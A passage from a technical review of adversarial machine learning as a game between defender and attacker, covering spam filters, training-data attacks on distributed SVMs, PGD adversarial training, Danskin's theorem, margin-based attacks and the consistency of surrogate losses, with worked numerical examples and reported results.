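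The bank in the fraud example would make this mistake. With cards at $20, the lenient detector costs it $550 per 1,000 transactions and the strict one $400. The fraudsters spend $203 on their ten disguises against the lenient detector but only $3 against the strict one. Subtracting their spending from the bank's costs gives $347 and $397, so in the zero-sum version the bank would choose the lenient detector, which actually costs it $150 more than the strict one. The fraudsters' $203 goes to the people who sell cards and email domains, not to the bank.

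### Three models and three different choices

In a slightly larger example, the robust, real and penalised objectives all give different results. The defender deploys one of three models, and the attacker leaves an input unchanged or makes a small or large perturbation. The attacker's payoff is the defender's loss minus the cost shown at the top of each column.

| Model | No perturbation (cost 0) | Small (cost 0.05) | Large (cost 0.5) |
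|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The attacker's payoffs against model A are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, so the large perturbation is best. The payoffs are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.10 against B, and 0.30, 0.47 and 0.05 against C, so the small perturbation is best against both.

| Model | Best response | Robust objective | Real objective | Penalised minimax objective |
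|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.40** |
| B | Small | 0.60 | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| C | Small | **0.55** | 0.52 | 0.47 |

A defender who commits first should choose B. The robust objective leads to C because it guards against a large perturbation that the attacker would not use against B or C. The real loss of C is only 0.02 higher than that of B. The penalised minimax objective leads to A only because the attacker has to spend 0.50 to defeat it, and the real loss of A is 0.90.

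At A, the most damaging perturbation is also the attacker's best response, so the robust and real objectives are equal. This does not help the defender, who should choose a different model. If the players moved at the same time, they would have to randomise, because for every pair of fixed choices, one of them would want to switch.

Now suppose that the attacker can only leave the input alone or make the small perturbation, and that neither carries a penalty. The small perturbation is then the best response to every model and causes the highest loss. All three objectives equal 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.52 for C, so minimizing any of them selects A.

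### Two published games that become zero-sum

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who tries to tell attackers from ordinary users by their behaviour, such as how often they access a server. An attacker who behaves in way v receives

r(v) − d·flag(θ, v).

Here r(v) is the reward from the attack, d is the cost of being caught, and flag(θ, v) is 1 if the classifier flags v and 0 if it doesn't. The defender receives

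−r(v) + d·flag(θ, v) − ((1 − q)/q)·f·F(θ),

where q is the probability that a user is an attacker, f is the cost of a false alarm and F(θ) is the share of ordinary users that the classifier flags. The factor (1 − q)/q comes from dividing the defender's whole payoff by q, which does not affect any choice.

The first two terms of the defender's payoff are the negative of the attacker's payoff, and the false-alarm term depends only on θ, so the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Dritsoula and colleagues add that the defender's loss from an attack could be D(v) instead of r(v). The difference between D(v) and r(v) depends only on v, and their players move at the same time, so the equilibria stay the same. If the defender committed first, the difference could change the best classifier.

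The reduction makes the game much easier to solve, since the defender's equilibrium strategy is the solution of a linear program. The defender can limit the search to classifiers that flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold, and usually has to choose the threshold at random. In one example, the attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if caught, the defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and a fifth of users are attackers. Over the range where both players randomise, each additional access gains the attacker 1 but raises the chance of being flagged by 1/120. The expected loss is 120 × 1/120 = 1, so the attacker is indifferent. The attacker uses each number of accesses in this range (0.8/0.2) × (140/120) = 4.67 times as often as ordinary users do, which makes the defender indifferent about flagging it.

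The defender's strategy also guarantees at least the equilibrium value of the payoff written above, whatever the attacker does. But if D(v) is larger than r(v) for some attacks, an attacker who ignores the equilibrium can do more damage than this guarantee implies.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This suits a publisher of fake news, who has already earned advertising money by the time a platform reacts, or the owner of a malicious app that an app store removes after some people have installed it. They say that it does not suit spam filtering, because a blocked message earns nothing. In that case the spammer gains r(v) and the recipient loses D(v) only if the message gets through. The difference between the two is

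(D(v) − r(v))·(1 − flag(θ, v)),

which depends on both the message and the filter, so neither of the rules above removes it.

Suppose a spammer sends two messages equally often. The first earns the spammer 10 and causes the recipient 1 unit of annoyance, while the second earns 5 and causes 3 units. A filter that can block only one message should block the second, which prevents 3 units of annoyance each time. A filter designed for the zero-sum game would block the first, because that deprives the spammer of 10. Both filters would block the same message if annoyance were a fixed multiple of earnings, because rescaling would then make the spammer's gain equal the recipient's loss.

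The other reduction concerns attacks on training data. Zhang and Zhu analyse a game on a network of computers that jointly train a linear classifier without sharing their data, in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (2017) and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2018). The 2018 paper proves that their training algorithm converges. The attacker takes over some of the computers and alters their training examples within a set limit. The defender minimises a penalty on large weights plus the hinge loss on the altered data. The attacker maximises the same quantity minus a penalty for each number changed.

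Zhang and Zhu point out that this cost does not depend on the defender's choice, so the defender can treat it as a constant and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. They then replace the count of changed numbers with the sum of the absolute changes and prove that the zero-sum game has an equilibrium and that its value is the same whichever player goes first.

That last result holds only for the zero-sum game. In the original game, a defender who can commit to a weight first may do better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one feature and the defender chooses its weight w to minimize an ordinary objective of ½w² + 3·max(0, 2 − w). An attack of strength δ, between 0 and 1, adds wδ to this objective and costs the attacker δ. At the equilibrium, w is 2 and δ is 1, so the defender's total is 2 + 2 = 4. If the defender instead commits to a weight just below 1, attacking costs the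 attacker more than it gains, and the defender's total is only about 3.5. The solution to the zero-sum game is still a weight of 2, because that game subtracts the attacker's cost of 1 from the 4, leaving 3. Zhang and Zhu's attacker interferes during training, before the defender has committed to any weights, so the equilibrium is a reasonable target for them, though it would be the wrong one for an attack on a deployed classifier.

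### Spam senders with their own aims

When the test fails, the defender can try to solve the leader-follower game as it stands. Brückner and Scheffer do this for spam filters by giving each player a loss of its own:

min_θ E[ℓ_D(θ, x + δ*, y)] + R(θ), where δ* minimises ℓ_A(θ, x + δ, y) + (λ/2)‖δ‖².

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by requiring the sender's loss ℓ_A to be convex and smooth. Each message then has a unique best response, which lies along the direction of the filter's weights, and standard software can find a locally optimal filter.

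If the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's, the inner problem becomes a separate maximisation for each message. The sender's objective still includes a distance penalty that the filter's does not, so Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty with their restricted set of messages, which is not equivalent in general. The sender's best response then maximises the filter's loss, so the test passes and the bilevel problem reduces to minimising a worst-case loss.

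They compared this worst-case version with one in which the sender has the logistic loss ln(1 + e^z), where z is the filter's spam score. This sender wants a low score for every message. The filter's owner wants a high score for spam but a low score for legitimate messages, so the two players' interests conflict only on spam. The single sender in this game represents everyone who sends email, honest or not, so the worst-case version assumes that people also disguise their legitimate messages as spam. In the logistic-loss version, the average legitimate message gained only 1.4 words and lost 1.6, even with the lowest penalty on changes.

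The two versions also treat spam differently when the sender is penalized for changing messages. At a spam score of 3, where the filter is confident that a message is spam, lowering the score slightly benefits the logistic-loss sender at a rate of 0.95 per unit, but the worst-case sender at a rate of only 0.05. At a score of −3, where the message already gets through, the rates are reversed. The logistic loss better matches the incentives of a real spammer, who has more reason to disguise blocked messages than delivered ones.

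Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in each of four collections. They tested the filters on later messages, divided into 20 periods per collection, and repeated the training 20 times. The table shows the number of periods, out of 80, in which each method on the left was significantly better or worse than the worst-case version of the game.

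| Compared with the worst-case version | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-loss game | 48 | 9 |
| Linear-loss game | 46 | 17 |
| Existing worst-case support vector machine | 39 | 10 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0 | 29 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 8 | 50 |

Preparing for the worst case thus worked better than ignoring the spammers, and modelling their aims worked better still. But the existing worst-case method, which lets the attacker rescale a message's features, also beat the worst-case game by a wide margin. It won 18 periods and lost 30 against the logistic-loss game. Part of the 48-to-9 result therefore comes from how the worst-case game limits the sender's changes, and only the rest can come from the zero-sum assumption.

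The senders in these collections were not responding to the filters under test, since they had sent their messages years earlier. The experiment shows which model best predicted how email would change over time, whatever the cause. In the collection that covered only a few months, most methods performed about equally well.

Brückner and colleagues studied the version in which both players move at the same time. They argue that a filter's owner should rely on a Nash equilibrium only if both players know each other's costs, both act rationally, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and each player chooses a strategy from a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either of them. This risk doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and all equilibria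 have the same payoffs.

For filters based on logistic regression with all messages weighted equally, they prove that the equilibrium is unique if the product of two weights, one on the filter's regularisation term and one on the sender's changes, is at least 1. In practice, their algorithms still reached a single solution when this product was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

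In Brückner and Scheffer's tests, simultaneous play did about as well as the leader-follower game. The logistic-loss game was significantly better than the equilibrium filter in 16 periods and worse in 14. The sender's aims therefore mattered more than the order of moves for predicting how spam would change.

### Attackers who want particular errors

Whether an attacker who gains only from certain wrong labels passes the test depends on the input. Suppose the attacker wants a network to read "stop" signs as "yield" signs, and the loss counts errors. If some perturbation in Δ produces "yield", it causes an error, which is the highest possible loss, so the test passes for that picture. If the attacker can only produce other wrong labels, no perturbation gains anything and all of them tie. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker would then cause an error despite gaining nothing from it. If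 attacking reduced the attacker's payoff even slightly, the attacker would leave the picture alone, and the robust objective would count an error that never happens.

Ehrenberg and colleagues use this observation to rank three settings by the lowest error a defender can achieve. This error is highest against an attacker who gains from any wrong label, lower or equal against one who gains from only some wrong labels, and lowest without an attack. The second comparison assumes that attackers never gain from a right label. A seller who wants a product to look expensive breaks this assumption when a network has placed the product in too low a price class. By moving it up to the correct class, the seller reduces the defender's loss, so the defender's penalty P for that picture is negative.

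They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against several kinds of attacker, all with a max-norm budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles. One attacker gained from errors within a group, such as labelling a dog "cat", and another from errors between groups, such as labelling a dog "truck". The last column of the table shows how a network trained against an attacker that gains from any error performs against the attacker in each row.

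| Attacker assumed in training | Unaltered pictures | Against that attacker | Against any-error attacker | Any-error network against that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one known label per class | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% | 68.6% |
| Wants errors between groups | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% | 67.4% |
| Wants errors within a group | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% | 49.6% |
| Wants any error | 79.8% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

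Knowing the attacker's aims added 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy under attack. In the first two rows, it also added 5 to 11 points on unaltered pictures. The gain is smallest for errors within a group, because ordinary attacks mostly produce such errors anyway, so the robust objective is already nearly right. With 100 classes instead of ten, knowing the one label the attacker wants raised accuracy against that attacker from 50.5% to 76.4%.

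Some of the reported gains depend on training settings. On a set of road signs, the same type of network had 64.9% accuracy against an attacker who wants errors within a group of signs, compared with 55.4% for the network trained against any error. But the two networks were trained with different batch sizes, each chosen because it worked well for that method. With the same batch size, the first network's accuracy falls to 57.0%, and the gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 1.6. For errors between groups of signs, a gain of 5.4 points remains.

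### Restricting what the attacker can change

A defender can also make the attacker more realistic by shrinking Δ without changing the payoffs. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) do this for spam and fake reviews. A language model turns each message into a vector, or list of numbers. The attacker may replace this vector with another if the cosine similarity between the two is above a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

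The example starts with a message warning that the recipient's account is compromised. A rewording with the same meaning has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735. The random letters are better at getting past the filter, giving the attacker a loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the rewording. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send gibberish, even though it sells nothing. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the random letters but still allows the rewording.

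Benfield and colleagues pose a bilevel problem in which each player has a separate loss. The defender's is the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m, and the attacker's is the same loss with the label reversed, ln(1 + e^m). Both depend only on the margin. Lowering it reduces the attacker's loss and raises the defender's, so the attacker's payoff is a strictly increasing function of the defender's loss. There is no penalty for changes within the allowed set, and each message has its own constraint. The bilevel problem therefore passes the test and is a robust objective with an unusual Δ. A defender could train on it as an ordinary min-max problem.

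A constraint on cosine similarity doesn't limit the length of a vector, so an attacker who can reach the wrong side of the decision boundary can keep lowering the margin by making the vector longer. The attacker therefore has no best response unless the defender also limits the length.

In the experiments, the filters learned from the oldest 2,000 messages in each dataset and classified messages from later years. Each threshold had 100 random starting points, and the attacker controlled two messages. The loosest threshold, 0.9, consistently gave lower median performance than 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.999, the results also varied much less between starting points than those of a similar model without the constraint. Benfield and colleagues conclude that an attacker with too much freedom produces unrealistic messages, and that a filter trained on them is worse at recognising real ones.

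The restricted model usually did best in the comparison with other methods. But that comparison used the best settings for each test year, which a defender could not know in advance. The results across starting points are better evidence because they don't depend on choosing settings this way.

### What it costs to prepare for the worst

In the three-model example, model C's loss never exceeds 0.55, its robust objective, whatever the attacker wants. Model B is better if the defender is right about the attacker's costs, but its loss can reach 0.60. The best model depends on the cost of the large perturbation.

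| Cost of the large perturbation | Real loss of A | Real loss of B | Real loss of C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | C |
| 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | B |
| Above 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | A |

Choosing B over C gains 0.02 if the cost is above 0.15 and loses 0.05 or 0.08 if it is lower. A defender who chooses A assumes the cost is above 0.65, and the loss triples if it is not.

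Past data may not be enough to determine how heavily to penalise the attacker's changes. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune the penalty on a spammer's changes using emails that arrived just after their training data. The penalty had almost no effect on the filter's performance on those emails, but a much stronger effect on later ones. They eventually fixed it at a value that worked well across many settings of the filter's own regularisation.

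The attacker's aims can be just as uncertain, and an attacker who learns the defender's assumption can exploit it. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a second type of network. The version trained to resist errors between animals and vehicles had 69.8% accuracy against an attacker who wanted such errors, but 23.8% against one who wanted errors within a group. The version trained against any error had 56.8% and 46.4% accuracy against the same two attackers. If one of these attackers alters every picture, the specialised network is more accurate on average only when the probability of facing the first attacker is above 63%. If most pictures are unaltered, the specialised network looks better, since it gets 80.3% of unaltered pictures right and the other gets 67.7%.

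A defender can sometimes bound the possible benefit of the leader-follower game without solving it. If the attacker maximises the defender's loss minus a penalty λc(δ), the real objective of every model lies between its penalised minimax objective and its robust objective. The real objective of the model with the lowest robust objective can therefore exceed the best achievable value by at most the difference between the minimum robust objective and the minimum penalised objective. In the three-model example, this difference is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and the actual excess is 0.02. If the difference is small, solving the bilevel problem is not worth the effort. For a neural network, the difference is only an estimate, because training may not find either minimum and the attack used in training may not find the attacker's maximum.

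## Training the defender: the inner search and the choice of loss

To minimise the robust objective, the defender has to find the worst perturbation of every training input, and find it again whenever the parameters change. No formula gives this perturbation for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a short search along the gradient, and their procedure is still the standard one.

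### The training loop

Each update of the parameters has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs from the training data.
2. Give each input x a random starting perturbation δ from Δ.
3. Keeping θ fixed, repeat δ ← Π(δ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δ, y))) a set number of times.
4. Keeping each δ fixed, take an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch: θ ← θ − η∇_θℓ(θ, x + δ, y), averaged over the batch.

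The third step is the attack. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should change, so every pixel moves by the step size α. If the perturbation leaves Δ, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. When Δ is a max-norm ball, this means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the defender's step.

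Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε is 8, α is 2, and the perturbation of two pixels starts at (5, −3). If the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, the search goes to (7, −5) and then to (9, −7), which the projection clips to (8, −7). The next step ends at (8, −8), a corner of the ball, and the search stays there unless one of the gradient's signs changes.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings with seven steps for CIFAR-10. With steps of 2, a search that starts at the centre can reach the surface in four steps and use the other three to move along it. Three steps would cover only 6 of the 8 units. For handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Each step requires another gradient, so seven-step training takes about eight times as long as ordinary training. They did not restart the search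 within a batch, because each input gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

A single large step takes far less computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks that way. Mądry and colleagues tried both methods on the same large network for CIFAR-10, and the table shows their results.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
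|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

After training on one-step attacks, the network was more accurate on pictures altered by such attacks than on unaltered ones, but it misclassified every picture under a seven-step attack. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations that depend on the true label, and the network had learned to predict the label from them.

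A longer search may still stop at a low peak of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but they had similar heights, with no outliers. A single search therefore does nearly as well as many, at least for attacks that follow the gradient. The experiment cannot rule out a much higher peak that gradient searches rarely reach.

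The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn to classify digits in ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against the multi-step attack.

### Differentiating through a maximum

The fourth step treats δ as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the largest value of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over Δ. If Δ is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

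∇φ(θ) = ∇_θℓ(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

A small change in θ may also shift the worst perturbation, but that shift adds only a second-order amount to the loss. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the maximum loss is θ²/2 and its slope is θ. At θ = 3 the slope is 3, and differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ at 3 also gives 3. If the search stops early at δ = 2, the defender computes a slope of 2 instead.

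Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Rectified linear units have kinks, and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands on a kink, and they observed that the loss on perturbed inputs fell steadily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but reports that training works well in practice against the type of perturbation used in training.

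A poor search can stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that when the loss has kinks, a perturbation short of the maximum may give a gradient of zero. This can happen with the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), on the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and a margin of 1.5. The perturbation (−0.25, −0.25) leaves a margin of 1.25, so the loss and its gradient are zero and the defender learns nothing. The worst perturbation, (−0.25, 0.25), lowers the margin to 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.25 and a nonzero gradient.

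### When several perturbations tie

If several perturbations maximise the loss, even a perfect search may give the defender a step that fails to lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any one of these perturbations lowers it, but Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*.

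The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when θ moves along the gradient, and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction. This holds if the worst-case loss is differentiable, but can fail where several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Cevher's slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple example. If the loss is θδ and δ lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation ties, and the gradient in θ at δ = 1 is 1, but a step in either direction raises |θ|.

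In that example θ = 0 is already the best choice, so no step could have helped. The mistake does more harm when a better choice exists. Suppose perturbation a gives a loss of 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂, perturbation b gives 1 + θ₁ − θ₂, and both parameters are currently zero. The gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Gradient used | Change in θ | Loss under a | Loss under b | Worst-case loss |
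|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a only | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| b only | (−0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One-third a, two-thirds b | (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on either perturbation alone makes the model worse against the other, and a smaller learning rate reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The mixture in the last row lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose computing such a mixture at every update, a method they call Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the defender as collecting a finite set of perturbations and looking for the weights on their gradients that give the steepest descent.

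Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but near-ties are common. Cevher shows that searches from different starting points end at distinct perturbations with similar losses. Suppose b's loss in the example starts at 0.99 instead of 1. A very small step against a's gradient then lowers the worst-case loss, but a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 1.09. In the next update, the defender may train on b and undo part of the progress against a.

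This is less of a problem if the loss is convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. Subgradient steps can temporarily raise the loss and still converge if they shrink at a suitable rate. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so these results do not apply to it.

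Latorre and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that mixing gradients was more stable and raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales signals inside a network. With rectified linear units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The counterexample therefore invalidates a proof that practitioners relied on, but does not give them a better method for the networks they usually train.

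### A high loss without an error

A second problem arises even if the search finds a unique maximum. If the loss counted errors, the attacker and defender would have exactly opposite interests. In practice both use cross-entropy, and the perturbation that maximises it may leave the predicted label correct even when another allowed perturbation would make it wrong.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that compares two possible outputs of a classifier with ten classes.

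| Perturbation | True class | Highest wrong class | Label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | Correct | −ln 0.11 = 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | Wrong | −ln 0.49 = 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and causes no error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas the predicted label also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With ten classes, a correct answer can have a loss as high as ln 10 (about 2.30), and a wrong answer can have a loss as low as ln 2 (about 0.69). A loss between these values can therefore come from either a correct or a wrong answer.

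With two classes, the cross-entropy ranges for correct and incorrect predictions do not overlap. A prediction is wrong when the true class has a probability below 1/2, which is when the loss exceeds ln 2. So if any allowed perturbation causes an error, the one with the highest cross-entropy does too.

The outputs in the table might never occur around the same input, so Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier where the problem does arise. It has two inputs and three classes, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the attacker can move the input up to 0.8 in Euclidean distance. The perturbation (0, 0.8) maximises cross-entropy. It gives scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the label is still correct, with a loss of 0.97. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which is an error, but the loss is only 0.92.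 The first perturbation lowers the true class's lead over both rivals equally, while the second lowers its lead over the third class only.

### Giving the attacker a different loss

Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the margin of a wrong class, meaning its score minus the true class's score. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that produces it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Unlike the error count, the margin changes gradually, so the attacker can follow its gradient. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the error and lowering it also limits the error. With three or more classes, the players' payoffs are no longer opposite, so the game is general-sum.

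Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each training input it works as follows.

1. For every wrong class j, start a separate perturbation δⱼ at random.
2. Take a set number of gradient steps that raise the margin of class j, projecting δⱼ back into Δ after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation that produced the largest margin.
4. Update θ to lower the cross-entropy on that perturbed input.

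With K classes, the attack needs K − 1 searches. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a ten-step attack takes 90 gradient steps per input instead of ten. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, it would take 9,990. The method also discards all but one of the perturbations it computes. Robey and colleagues propose a smoothed version that trains on all of them and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

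They argue that the usual use of cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" about robustness, which goes too far. The robust objective divided by ln 2 still limits the error under attack, and the margin attack tightens that limit. If e is 1 when some allowed perturbation causes an error and 0 otherwise, and the searches are exact, then

e ≤ (cross-entropy after the margin attack)/ln 2 ≤ (highest cross-entropy)/ln 2.

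In the three-class example, these values are 1, 1.33 and 1.40. Neither limit is useful when the average is above ln 2, since the error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. The mismatch is more serious for someone testing a model, because an attack that misses errors makes the model look more robust than it is.

### How much the mismatch explains

Robey and colleagues expected their method to prevent robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test pictures usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines as training continues. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The table compares each network's best saved copy, chosen on held-out data, with its last. APGD is a version of projected gradient search that adjusts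 its own step size.

| Training method | Unaltered, best | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
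| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Under the 40-step attack, the standard network lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy between its best and last copies, while the ten-step BETA network lost 0.2. Under APGD the standard network lost only 1.7 points, but APGD was the weaker attack on the last copy, leaving it with higher accuracy than the 40-step attack did. The lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks tested fell from 43.6% to 39.5% for the standard network and from 44.3% to 44.1% for the BETA network. The standard network therefore overfitted more in this experiment, regardless of which attack is used to measure it.

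The best copies from the two methods, however, are within a point of each other under both attacks in the table when training uses ten steps. A defender who saves the network regularly and keeps the best copy gets nearly the same robustness from standard training with a fraction of the computation. If using the wrong loss for the attacker were the main limit on robustness, correcting it should have raised the robustness of the best copy as well.

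Twenty-step BETA has a higher peak, but it takes 180 gradient steps per input compared with ten for the standard network, so part of the gain may come from searching more. The same may be true of the difference in robust overfitting, because BETA changes the attacker's loss and also makes nine searches per input, and the table does not separate the two effects. Training with nine cross-entropy searches per input and keeping the worst result would be a fairer comparison.

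Other changes to training have achieved higher robust accuracy without giving the attacker a margin loss. Adversarial weight perturbation, for example, also perturbs the network's weights during training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 50.1% for a network similar to ResNet-18, under a test at least as demanding as APGD alone.

The margin attack works well for testing models. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a 30-step BETA attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, in a fifth of the time on average. But a targeted version of APGD, which also aims at particular wrong classes and is already part of AutoAttack, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine. The results support attacking the wrong classes separately more than they support BETA in particular.

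### When a surrogate is consistent under attack

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average towards the minimum also drives the error to its minimum. The common convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker, but can become inconsistent when there is one, even with only two classes.

Suppose one input has the label +1 half of the time and −1 the other half. A model that always gives the same label is wrong 50% of the time, with or without an attack. A second model has a score of 0.01 at some points within the attacker's reach and −0.01 at others. The attacker can always move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so this model is wrong 100% of the time under attack. Its logistic loss under attack is ln(1 + e^0.01) = 0.698, barely above the minimum of ln 2 = 0.693. Scores even closer to zero bring the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error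 stays at 100%.

A non-convex loss can avoid this. For example, the loss could be 1 for any margin below 0, fall linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and stay at 0 for larger margins. The wavering model then has a loss of 1, while a model with a constant score of 1 has a loss of 0 on one label and 1 on the other, or 0.5 on average. Minimising this loss therefore favours the constant model. However, such a loss is harder to train on because it is flat wherever the model is wrong.

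In the literature Robey and colleagues review, two groups concluded that no convex surrogate has the corresponding property for single inputs, called calibration, when the classifier is linear, though some non-convex surrogates do. A third group challenged that conclusion. Robey and colleagues leave the analysis of BETA to future work. With two classes, however, the margin attack and the cross-entropy attack choose the same perturbation, so the wavering model is a counterexample for BETA too.

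An adequate surrogate has to control both a model's excess error without an attack and the probability that its label changes somewhere within the attacker's reach. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that a two-class model's error under attack exceeds the lowest error possible without one by at least half the sum of these two terms and at most the whole sum. For the wavering model the terms are 0 and 1, and its error under attack is 0.5 above that minimum, exactly half the sum. The logistic loss fails here because it hardly penalises a change of label when the scores are close to zero.

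The counterexample needs an input whose label is truly uncertain. Most photographs in the standard datasets have one clear label, so inconsistency probably explains less of the remaining error on these datasets than it would for, say, borderline loan applications.

### Checking a trained model

A model that withstands one attack on an input might still fail against a stronger one, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Careful testers run several attacks and count the model as correct on an input only if it withstands all of them.

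The simplest way to improve the search is to use more steps and more starting points. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step attack from one random start, but 89.3% against a 100-step attack from 20 starts. Restarts help most when an attack succeeds only occasionally. If one run has a 30% chance of finding an error on a picture, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%.

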